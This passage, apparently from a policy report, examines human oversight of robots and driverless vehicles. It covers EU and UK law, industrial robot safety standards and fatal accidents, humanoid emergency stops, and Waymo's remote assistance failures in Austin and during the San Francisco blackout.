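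The function must be active, but surveillance need not be permanent, so a screen might be on and receiving data while the helper is doing something else. If the connection fails as the robot enters a fire doorway, two rules conflict. The robot must not operate without the function, but a lost connection must not create a hazard, and a robot that stops there could block the doorway. The manufacturer has to design for this case, perhaps by having the robot leave the doorway before it shuts down.

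The regulation relies little on human vigilance. An autonomous mobile machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even while following a remote order. From January 2027, a new robot's scanner must therefore still be able to stop the machine, whatever the helper orders. The robot must also work in an enclosed, protected zone or be able to detect people, animals and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. For all machinery, reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations, and an emergency stop may back up other safeguards but not replace them. Designers of all machinery must also take account of the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

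### Double regulation or a gap in protection?

Supporters of the move say that manufacturers would otherwise have faced two overlapping laws. Under the original AI Act, a learned detector that triggers a robot's brakes might have had to meet one set of requirements as high-risk AI and another as part of a machine. The same fault can also be interpreted differently under each law. The supervision rules strengthen this case because they were written with mobile machines in mind, which makes them more useful for those machines than the general language of Article 14.

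The Omnibus's preamble contains an argument against the move. It says that the machinery rules and the AI Act "might lead to overlaps", but also that the Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks particular to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Manufacturers could already include the Act's risk assessment in the one they do for the machine. On this view, the problem was mostly paperwork, and guidance might have solved it.

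Opponents can also point out that if the Commission misses its deadline, there will be a period when high-risk AI in robots is subject only to the general machinery rules, while comparable AI in lifts falls under Article 14. Meeting the deadline would avoid this gap, because the AI Act's own rules for products would not have applied before August 2028 either.

The more lasting gap concerns deployers. Article 26 is not among the articles of the AI Act that the delegated acts must reflect. The acts will also amend an annex about the design and construction of machines, which is poorly suited to rules about a care home's staffing. So the manufacturer of the medicine robot will have to make oversight possible, but the Omnibus does not guarantee that the care home will have to assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it. The general duty to support staff's understanding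 of AI may not fill the gap because, read literally, the amended Act will not apply that duty to high-risk AI in machinery once the classification rules take effect in August 2028.

Other laws fill part of the gap. EU rules on work equipment require employers to inform and train the workers who use it, and the Machinery Regulation lets member states set requirements to protect people while a machine is in use. But the work equipment rules mainly protect workers, and the person with the walking frame is a resident. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the effect of the move as an exclusion from the AI Act's technical obligations. The delegated acts should largely restore those obligations for design, but a provision modelled on Article 26 would still be needed for deployers, in national law if not in EU law.

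The rules for Section A products may also change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit certain AI Act duties because product law protects people at least as well. It can limit the design rules in Article 14 but not the duty in Article 26 to appoint competent overseers, so hospitals and building owners will probably keep that duty.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

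Britain took a different approach in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies only to road vehicles. The Act first establishes who is responsible for the driving. A vehicle passes its self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't pass the test by relying on an alert driver to catch the car's errors.

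Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. If a vehicle makes journeys with nobody on board who is responsible for taking over, as driverless taxis do, it also needs a licensed operator to oversee it and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Either company can face penalties, and giving the regulator false safety information or withholding safety information can be a crime.

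The Act calls a person in the seat who could take control the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, that person generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. If it runs a red light, the authorities pursue the company. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The car can also signal the user to take over. It must give the user enough time to do so and deal safely with a user who does not respond, but the user's immunity ends when that time runs out.

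The AI Act has no protection comparable to Britain's. An employer must train a nurse who oversees a pump, but the Act does not assure her that she is safe from blame if the pump makes an error while she is with another patient. The British protection covers criminal offences but not compensation, and it applies only to a person inside the vehicle, so it excludes an employee who helps the car from a remote centre.

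The immunity also cannot apply until the government authorises vehicles with a user-in-charge. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It brought forward small commercial pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme.

### Which EU rule applies to which machine?

The dates below are for new models. Medical devices, lifts and vehicles must also meet their existing product laws.

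| Machine | Oversight rule in the EU | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Machinery Regulation's rules on stopping and human error, plus its supervision rules if the robot is mobile and autonomous | 20 January 2027 |
| Factory robot with high-risk AI | The same, plus AI requirements from the delegated acts; Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly | AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
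| Lift | Articles 14 and 26, if the AI is a safety component; software that only shortens waiting times would not normally count | 2 August 2028 |
| Heating optimiser that only sets schedules | Neither article | – |
| Heating optimiser that controls a gas burner | Articles 14 and 26, if its failure could endanger people and the appliance needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Medical device | Articles 14 and 26, if the AI is the device or a safety component and the device needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
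| Driverless taxi | EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles and national traffic law; Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly | Approval rules since 2022; no fixed date for AI requirements |

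## Who oversees robots in factories, warehouses and homes?

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, divides the safety work between manufacturers (Part 1) and the integrators who install the robots (Part 2), as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains. ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025. Neither part is addressed to employers, whose duties come mainly from workplace safety law.

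### Three risk assessments

An industrial robot usually leaves the factory as an arm and a controller with no assigned task. The same arm might later pack peppers or cut steel, so its manufacturer cannot assess the danger from a blade that somebody else will attach. The scope of Part 1 therefore covers intended use and only misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer" (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). Part 2 limits misuse in the same way, to what the integrator can reasonably foresee (ISO, 2025).

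On an invented line where an arm lifts boxes of peppers off a conveyor, the work might divide like this:

| Party | Assesses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The arm and its built-in safety functions | How far the arm travels after a stop signal at full speed and load |
| Integrator | The whole cell, meaning the arm with its gripper, conveyor and fences | Whether someone reaching for a jammed box comes within range of the arm |
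| Employer | How its own staff use and maintain the cell, and what has changed since handover | Whether the night shift climbs over the conveyor to clear jams |

The integrator must give the employer a manual that covers the whole cell, its intended use, its range of motion and the training staff need. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that many factories buy the equipment and assemble it themselves. Part 2 then applies to them, though they may not realise it.

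Each assessment is limited by what its author knows. If the factory does not tell the integrator that boxes jam twenty times a shift, the integrator may design a cell that people are supposed to enter only once a week. Workers who have to follow a long shutdown procedure for every jam will be tempted to skip it.

### Why most risk controls are automatic

The oldest control is a fence with an interlocked gate that disables the robots when someone opens it. Anyone who goes in also hangs a personal padlock on the open gate so that nobody can close it and restart the robots with someone inside. This kind of procedure is known as lockout/tagout in American safety rules.

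Where there is no fence, a scanner can measure how close people are and stop the robot before they reach it. This is speed and separation monitoring. In simplified form, the robot must stop if a person comes closer than:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin for measurement error

Engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the scanner and controller react in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the required distance between the person and the arm is about 1.1 metres. If a worker with a stop button replaced the scanner and took 1.5 seconds to react, the required distance would be about 4.7 metres, and few production lines have that much room.

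When a robot works so close to people that contact is likely, the integrator limits the force of the contact. A 2016 technical specification set the limit at 140 newtons for a hand caught against a surface and 65 newtons for the face. The new edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the rules for these collaborative robots and, according to the safety equipment seller IDEC, adds a clause on assessing contact between the operator and moving parts. The integrator has to assess the arm with its tool attached, because a knife can cut deeply at a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper.

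The emergency stop is a backup for when these controls fail or nobody foresaw the danger. The 2025 edition also provides for a "normal stop". IBF Solutions says this should halt the robot safely, for instance without dropping its load, and reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Without a normal stop, workers may press the emergency stop for every small interruption.

One common control requires a person's continuous involvement. A technician who programs a robot from inside the cell holds a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and at no more than 250 millimetres per second. It stops if the technician clenches the switch in fright or lets go, so, unlike a stop button, the switch still works if the technician faints.

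People oversee industrial robots mainly by setting and maintaining limits. The integrator chooses the separation distance, an engineer tests it, and a supervisor makes sure everyone in the cell has a padlock on the gate.

### The death of Regina Elsea

On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine at Ajin USA's factory in Cusseta, Alabama, where robots welded parts for Hyundai and Kia. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, had worked there for about three months. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order* reconstructs the day from 71 minutes of security video.

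Workers walked in and out of the robot cells without hanging their padlocks on the gates, and a supervisor working nearby did not stop them. An assembly manager and several others then entered the cell with the faulty machine. The supervisor and Elsea followed them in, and nobody had locked the gate. Elsea was standing half a metre from the supervisor when a robot arm suddenly started up and crushed her against another machine. She died the next morning.

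The written procedure was adequate. It had seven steps with photographs, and the fourth told staff to check that everyone entering had a lock on the gate. But welding dust settled on the sensors, so workers often had to go in and wipe them. Elsea could not have reached the faulty sensor from the front of the cell, and no light curtain (a row of light beams that stops the robot when someone crosses it) protected the place where she stood.

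Managers had known about the problem for at least 20 months. In October 2014 the head of administration warned them by email that some managers condoned improper lockout. The safety manager sent further warnings in November 2015 and May 2016, six weeks before the accident. An inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, toured the factory in March 2016. He found unguarded welding machines but saw nobody break the lockout rules, perhaps because people follow procedures more carefully in front of an inspector.

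Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout standard and admitted that the robot could not have started if the workers had followed the procedure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, the court imposed a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and ordered the company to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. It also imposed three years' probation, with an outside auditor overseeing a new safety plan. OSHA had separately cited the company for 51 violations. In February 2023, more than six years after Elsea's death, a judge upheld most of them, and OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) puts the penalties at more than $1.3 million.

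Both cases were against the company, not the manager or the supervisor in the cell. Elsea had also broken the written rule, but in the 15 minutes before the robot struck her, supervisors had watched workers break it at least five times. OSHA's regional administrator blamed shortcuts to minimise downtime, and that pressure affects supervisors as much as operators. A safety case that relied on supervisors to catch workers who skipped the lockout would therefore have relied on a check that could fail for the same reason.

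A death in South Korea shows how supervision can also be missed when two companies are involved. On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots, which had sent him to check the machine, according to The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). Police told CBS News they were investigating both technical defects and human error. The robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes. Video indicated that the man had approached with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the robot. A police official denied that the robot had confused a man with a box, because "this wasn't a very sophisticated machine". A visiting technician may know the robot better than anyone at the plant, but the plant controls the site and often the power supply, so the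 two companies have to agree in advance who will lock out the machine.

### How many people do robots injure?

No country's figures give a reliable rate of robot injuries. In the United States, the federal research institute NIOSH identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017). A later keyword search of the same census of workplace deaths found only 41, even though it covered two more years. Such counts differ partly because injury records had no standard code for robots, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. In 78% of the 41 deaths, a robot struck the person while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

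The kind of non-fatal injury depends on the type of robot. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly resulting in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, typically resulting in a broken leg or foot. Employers have to report only amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, and many states run their own schemes, so 77 is far below the true total.

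South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* attributes 75.7% of claims to robotic arms for collaborative work in a shared space. That share does not prove that collaborative arms are more dangerous than fenced ones, because people spend more time near collaborative arms and a bruise can lead to a claim. To compare the two, researchers would need to know how many hours people worked beside each.

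### When the task, the software or the site changes

*Physical AI*, by the law firm CMS, describes the traditional robot as a machine that followed a script in a shielded cell and stopped if a workpiece was out of place. Most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use are still single-purpose machines, according to *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). The three risk assessments suit such a robot because it behaves in use as it did when it was tested.

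General-purpose robots undermine the manufacturer's assessment first, because almost any household or factory task is a foreseeable use of a robot that takes spoken instructions, and nobody can test every task. Rachman and colleagues also point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day.

The integrator's assessment goes out of date when the site changes. Suppose an integrator maps a warehouse in March and sets the robots' speed according to how far they can see at each junction. In November, staff stack extra pallets beside the aisles for the holiday season. The robots' brakes and software are unchanged, but a worker can now step out from behind a pallet a metre from a robot.

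Software updates can have the same effect without any visible change. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, warn that an upgrade may silently break a sequence of tasks that used to work. An update might also make an arm swing wider than it did when the integrator measured the separation distance. The manufacturer that sends the update may never have seen the site, the integrator may have finished its contract years ago, and the employer may not know that anything has changed. Qin and colleagues propose testing whether updates cause such problems, how quickly robots respond to a human override, and whether their records show who authorised an action. The paper does not show how robots already in use would score. For now, an employer can write into the contract that no update takes effect until someone has repeated the relevant safety tests.

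Engineers often keep the safety functions out of the learned software, as EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) advocates. The learned software plans the route, and a separate scanner with fixed rules stops the robot if anyone comes too close, so an update to the planner cannot disable the brakes. This works well for collisions, because distance and speed are easy to measure, but less well for other hazards. For example, the scanner cannot detect whether the robot is carrying towels or a pan of hot oil.

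Auditors face similar difficulties. In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) turned the Act's duties on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into audit criteria, and applied these to robots that clean hospital ventilation systems and learn by trial and error. Auditing helped with compliance and improved the system if it began early. But existing audit methods, which mostly suit software that doesn't control a machine, were not sufficient, because good results in simulation do not guarantee safety in the real world. A simulated duct may lack the grease or loose panel that makes a real robot slip. The auditors also faced learned software whose decisions are hard to explain and duties spread over several organisations. One case can't show how many dangerous faults such audits would find, but the criteria should remain useful now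 that machinery will get its AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation.

### The emergency stop on a humanoid

When a factory arm loses power, brakes hold its joints in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so if someone presses a stop button that cuts its power, it may fall on them. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD said that running up to a humanoid to press a stop button increases the risk, and that many humanoids have no stop button. Hu (2026) reported the remarks in *机器人出事故谁担责？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

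If a humanoid robot 1.7 metres tall, with its weight spread evenly, fell over without bending, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour). If its knees folded, it would fall at a different speed and in a different direction. A light robot would do less damage than a heavy one.

Leaving a malfunctioning humanoid switched on can be dangerous too. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Unitree H1 that lost control and damaged equipment during testing in July 2025. It also cites a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

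Alternatively, the robot can make a controlled stop, kneeling or sitting down before its power goes off, but this relies on the balance software, which may be the part that has failed. A separate monitor could cut the power if the robot does not start to kneel within a set time, but the robot would then fall anyway. The employer can also keep people more than the robot's body length away, and a remote stop button would let them stop it without approaching. This is practical in a fenced part of a warehouse but not in a home, where a robot that must stay two metres from people could not hand them a drink.

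Since 2025, ISO has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO standards commonly take about three years to write, and this one will not cover homes. ISO 10218-1 also excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. The closest standard for a home or care-home robot is ISO 13482, on personal care robots. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, devices that assist a person's movements and machines that carry people. ISO has since worked on a revision to cover service robots more broadly. A manufacturer that builds a home humanoid to the 2014 edition has to work out for itself how the robot should stop.

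### Home robots that an employee can steer

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home that weighs about 30 kilograms. If NEO cannot do a chore by itself, the customer can book a session in which a 1X employee looks through its cameras and directly controls its movements, which goes further than remote assistance.

Under the arrangement 1X described at the launch, the customer decides when an employee may connect, can put rooms off limits and can have the software blur people in the picture. The employee controls what the robot does during the session. The company trains the employee, writes the software that enforces the limits and decides how fast and how strongly the robot can move.

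The customer's controls mostly protect privacy and do little to prevent injuries. Some may make an injury more likely, since a blurred figure could be harder to recognise as a toddler reaching for the robot's hand. The customer could watch the robot, but many people will book sessions for when they are at work. If the connection then fails while the robot is carrying a pan of boiling water, nobody is there to take it. The robot has to be able to put the pan down safely by itself, and only the company can design and test that ability.

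When a robot is used in a home, no integrator has assessed the house and no employer is responsible for training the people who live there. The AI Act does not count someone who uses a system for private purposes as a deployer, so a family does not have to appoint a competent overseer. A manufacturer whose employee steers the robot around the home is better placed to take on that role, in addition to its existing duties. It could begin by checking each home for stairs, pets and small children before the first session, as an integrator would check a factory floor.

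## What happens when one remote person helps many machines?

A 1X employee who steers a home robot works with one machine for a whole session. At driverless taxi companies, a remote helper looks at one car for a few seconds, answers a question and moves on to the next, which may be in another city. The helper can give a wrong answer, as one did in Austin in January 2026. Answers can also arrive late when too many cars send questions at once, as happened in San Francisco three weeks earlier.

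### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop-sign arms were out. An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was the first vehicle coming the other way to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

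This sequence comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. There was no crash. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered. That traffic may have misled the agent, but the account doesn't describe what was on the agent's screen or how long the agent looked at it. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

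Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to clear the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. In the January case, the car moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer, so better traffic prediction might not have prevented it.

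A wrong "no" to that question sends an empty car past children who may be crossing, while a wrong "yes" keeps it waiting for perhaps a minute. The software could therefore act on a "yes" at once but ask a second agent to confirm a "no", or keep the car still until the bus moves. A second agent would add less protection than it seems to, because both agents would be looking through the same cameras.

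In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the software fix worked. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Citations are a weak measure because they depend on someone recording and pursuing the violation. NHTSA is still investigating why the later violations happened, so it is not known how many involved an agent's wrong answer.

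### What seven companies told a senator

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that develop or run driverless vehicles. His office summarised the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. One question was how long a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the helper, a delay known as latency.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
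|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 | No |
| Motional | 300 to the helper, 80 back | Not reported | No |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported | No |
| Tesla | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Not reported | No, though a tool it has used only in training can nudge a stopped car at 2 mph |
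| Zoox | Not reported | 333 | No |

Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk, because no federal standard sets a limit. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such delays matter much less when a stationary car is waiting for an answer, because the helper needs far longer than that to look at the picture. Waymo told Markey that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and the scene can change in that time whichever country the helper is in.

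The office also criticises Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules where its cars drive. The concern is reasonable, since someone who has never driven in the United States may not know when a school bus stops traffic in both directions. However, the Austin case is poor evidence for it, because the agent was in Michigan and was asked whether the signals were on, which doesn't require knowledge of Texas law.

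None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argues that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. Motional came closest, reporting that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles has fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%, but it did not give the total number of interactions.

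Waymo considers the raw number of requests immaterial, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a good reason to publish both the number of requests and the number of answers that changed what a car did. Markey had asked for both. Without them, people outside the company can't work out how much the cars depend on the agents or how often the agents are wrong.

### Can the car reject bad advice?

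All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its system can reject an agent's suggestions, and gave the example of a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

The example is convincing for paths, because the car's sensors measure where the cyclist is and the software can check the agent's suggestion against that measurement. But the car sends a question such as "is this a school bus with active signals?" when its own reading of the scene is uncertain, so it has little information with which to check the answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says that the Austin case "casts doubt" on the companies' assurance. More precisely, the case suggests that the assurance holds for obstacles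 the car can measure but not for the meaning of a light or a sign.

A similar case occurred before Austin. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, according to a Forbes report cited in Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*. A moped rider lost control and fell, apparently in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported.

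### About 70 agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo describes the work of its remote agents in *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. The agents do not watch the cars. They wait in a common pool until a car sends a request, give their advice and return to the pool. The 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police and works only in the United States.

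In most cases the car resolves the problem itself and continues without the remote agent's help. When the car has to wait for a reply before moving, a human is in the loop for that one movement.

Agents who answer requests avoid the long, uneventful watching that wears down attention. But an agent who switches between cars sees each scene without knowing what led up to it, and has only seconds to take it in. Waymo measures how long its agents take to handle requests as well as whether they answer correctly, which could discourage an agent from taking a second look at a bus.

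Waymo's letter treats the ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, although the figures it published imply about 43 cars per agent. That ratio says little without the workload:

agents busy = cars on the road × requests per car per hour × seconds per answer ÷ 3,600

Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each sends two requests an hour that need an answer, and each answer takes 20 seconds. These rates are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones.

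| Assumed situation | Requests per hour | Agents busy |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cars at the ordinary rate | 6,000 | 33 |
| Half of them send five times as many requests | 18,000 | 100 |
| All of them send five times as many | 30,000 | 167 |
| 20,000 cars at the ordinary rate | 40,000 | 222 |

On an ordinary day, 70 agents would be more than enough. If the cars send requests independently, the number of busy agents varies around 33 with a standard deviation of about 6, so all 70 would almost never be busy by chance. The centre runs short of agents when many cars meet the same problem at once, so a company cannot plan its staffing as if requests were independent.

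In the third situation, 70 agents could answer only 12,600 of the 30,000 requests an hour. If each car stands still until it gets an answer, the queue grows until only about 1,260 cars are moving, because that many generate 12,600 requests an hour. The other 1,740 would be waiting, for more than eight minutes on average. The number waiting could be lower if cars resolve some questions themselves. It could be higher if stationary cars block the ones behind them, or because Waymo certifies agents for particular kinds of request, so not every free agent can take the next one.

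Better software doesn't necessarily solve this. Waymo says that its cars send fewer requests per mile than they used to and that staffing will change accordingly. Suppose the ordinary rate falls to one request every two hours. About 8 agents would then be busy, and a company might keep 20 on duty. A blackout that still produced ten requests per car per hour would require 167 agents, so the shortage would be much worse than with 70 on duty. The company therefore has to staff for the worst hour it intends to operate through, or take cars off the road before then. This choice becomes more pressing as fleets grow, and Claims Journal has carried reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000.

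### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), which reported on a hearing about the blackout in March 2026. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

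The cars already had a suitable rule for dark traffic signals, which was to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes also sent a request for confirmation, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. These checks made sense for each car separately and had worked during smaller outages. This time hundreds of cars sent requests at once, and the resulting backlog slowed the answers and helped to block the streets.

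Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over. It then changed the software to give cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests in the next blackout, but it also removes some human checks. Whether that is safer overall depends on how often the agents caught mistakes, another figure that Waymo has not published.

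In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests further explanations. Companies may handle overload badly, so that delays grow more than the shortage of staff would explain. Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking one another. An agent who frees the car at the back of a jam achieves nothing, so someone has to decide which car should move first, and a system that treats every request separately can't do that.

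Smith also asks whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached a safe state. Engineers classify a car like Waymo's as "level 4", meaning that it can bring itself to a safe stop without a person's help. Smith says that if a car waits for advice in a live lane where a human driver would not have stopped, it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system may depend on a person to take over. A safety case can't treat stopping as harmless if the car may block an ambulance, and the same applies to the medicine robot in a fire doorway.

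At the hearing, the city's emergency services complained that Waymo had been too slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour in one case. The company apologised and described improvements, including a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or the ratio of remote staff to cars.

ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports new gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, after which the mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. New rules in Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)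 that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

### Is a remote assistant a driver?

Koopman also objects to the title "remote assistant", which he thinks the industry uses to avoid accountability for human mistakes. He argues this using an imaginary vehicle that follows a fixed track along a public road, so the only decision left is whether to stop or go at traffic lights.

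Koopman starts with a driver who sits in the vehicle and works the pedals. If she accelerates into a red light and hits someone, she has breached her duty of care, and the victim can also sue her employer. Koopman then changes one detail at a time. The company moves her to a remote centre with a video feed, and later replaces her pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Next, the vehicle obeys most lights by itself while she watches for errors. Then it stops whenever its software is uncertain and displays the prompt "Is this light green or red?"

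Once the software is reliable enough, the drivers no longer watch all the time. They work in a call centre and connect to a vehicle only when a prompt appears. Their button presses are among many inputs to machine-learning software, but engineers have trained that software so that pressing "go" almost always makes the vehicle go. Finally, without changing the technology, the company renames the drivers "remote assistants" and announces that they give advice and do not directly control the vehicle. Koopman finds no step at which the person obviously stopped being a driver.

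He concludes that anyone whose advice is highly likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety should owe other road users a duty of care. The Austin agent meets that test, but someone who checks whether a parked car needs cleaning does not.

The companies reply that the automated system does all the driving and can reject advice. This is a fair description when an agent suggests a path around a lorry, since the software still has to check every metre of it. It is less persuasive in Koopman's traffic light example, where the agent's answer practically decides whether the vehicle moves. How well the reply holds therefore depends on the kind of request, and companies could measure this by recording how often a car does the opposite of what the agent said.

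A company is a legal person and can itself be negligent, so Koopman goes too far when he says that companies are immune from negligence suits over harm their technology causes. He reasons that negligence applies to people and not products, which would leave victims with harder and more expensive product liability claims. But an injured person could argue that the company had too few agents, trained them badly, wrote a confusing prompt or kept its fleet on the road during a blackout. A court could accept any of these arguments without calling anybody a driver. If an employee gave a careless answer, the court would ask whether that employee owed the victim a duty of care, and the job title the company chose would not decide the answer.

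A victim may still struggle to hold the company liable for a remote agent's mistake. Waymo supervises its overseas agents through outside vendors, and an employer's liability for its employees may not extend to a contractor's staff. The victim would also need the prompt, the camera images and a record of the agent's workload at that moment, all of which the company holds. A legislature can also shift responsibility by law, which a job title can't do. Koopman cites an Oklahoma law that, by his account, makes the computer responsible, although a computer cannot pay compensation or answer questions.

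Treating every agent as a driver could also be unfair. The agent in Michigan did not choose the wording of the prompt, the camera angle or the rule that one "No" was enough to release the car. Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* divides the work into six roles: operator (or driver), supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. In the ordinary sense of these words, the Austin agent was a decider, and the team that deals with the police after a collision are responders. These roles are more useful than a choice between "driver" and "assistant" because a regulator could set different training requirements and workload limits for each role.

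### Testing the support centre before an emergency

Solum (2026), in *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*, reprints the abstract of "Backroom Drivers", a forthcoming essay by Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo. Wansley calls the helpers "remote facilitators" and considers their role safety-critical whether they give advice or steer. He wants regulators to uncover unreasonable risks in advance but let companies decide how to manage them. He proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing.

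In an adversarial audit, auditors try to find failures. At a robotaxi company, they might insert recorded scenes of school buses into the agents' normal work and count the wrong answers. Waymo has commissioned a different kind of audit. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. An audit of compliance can't settle whether the guidance itself is strict enough, and Koopman strongly disagrees with any suggestion in it that remote assistants have no role in safety.

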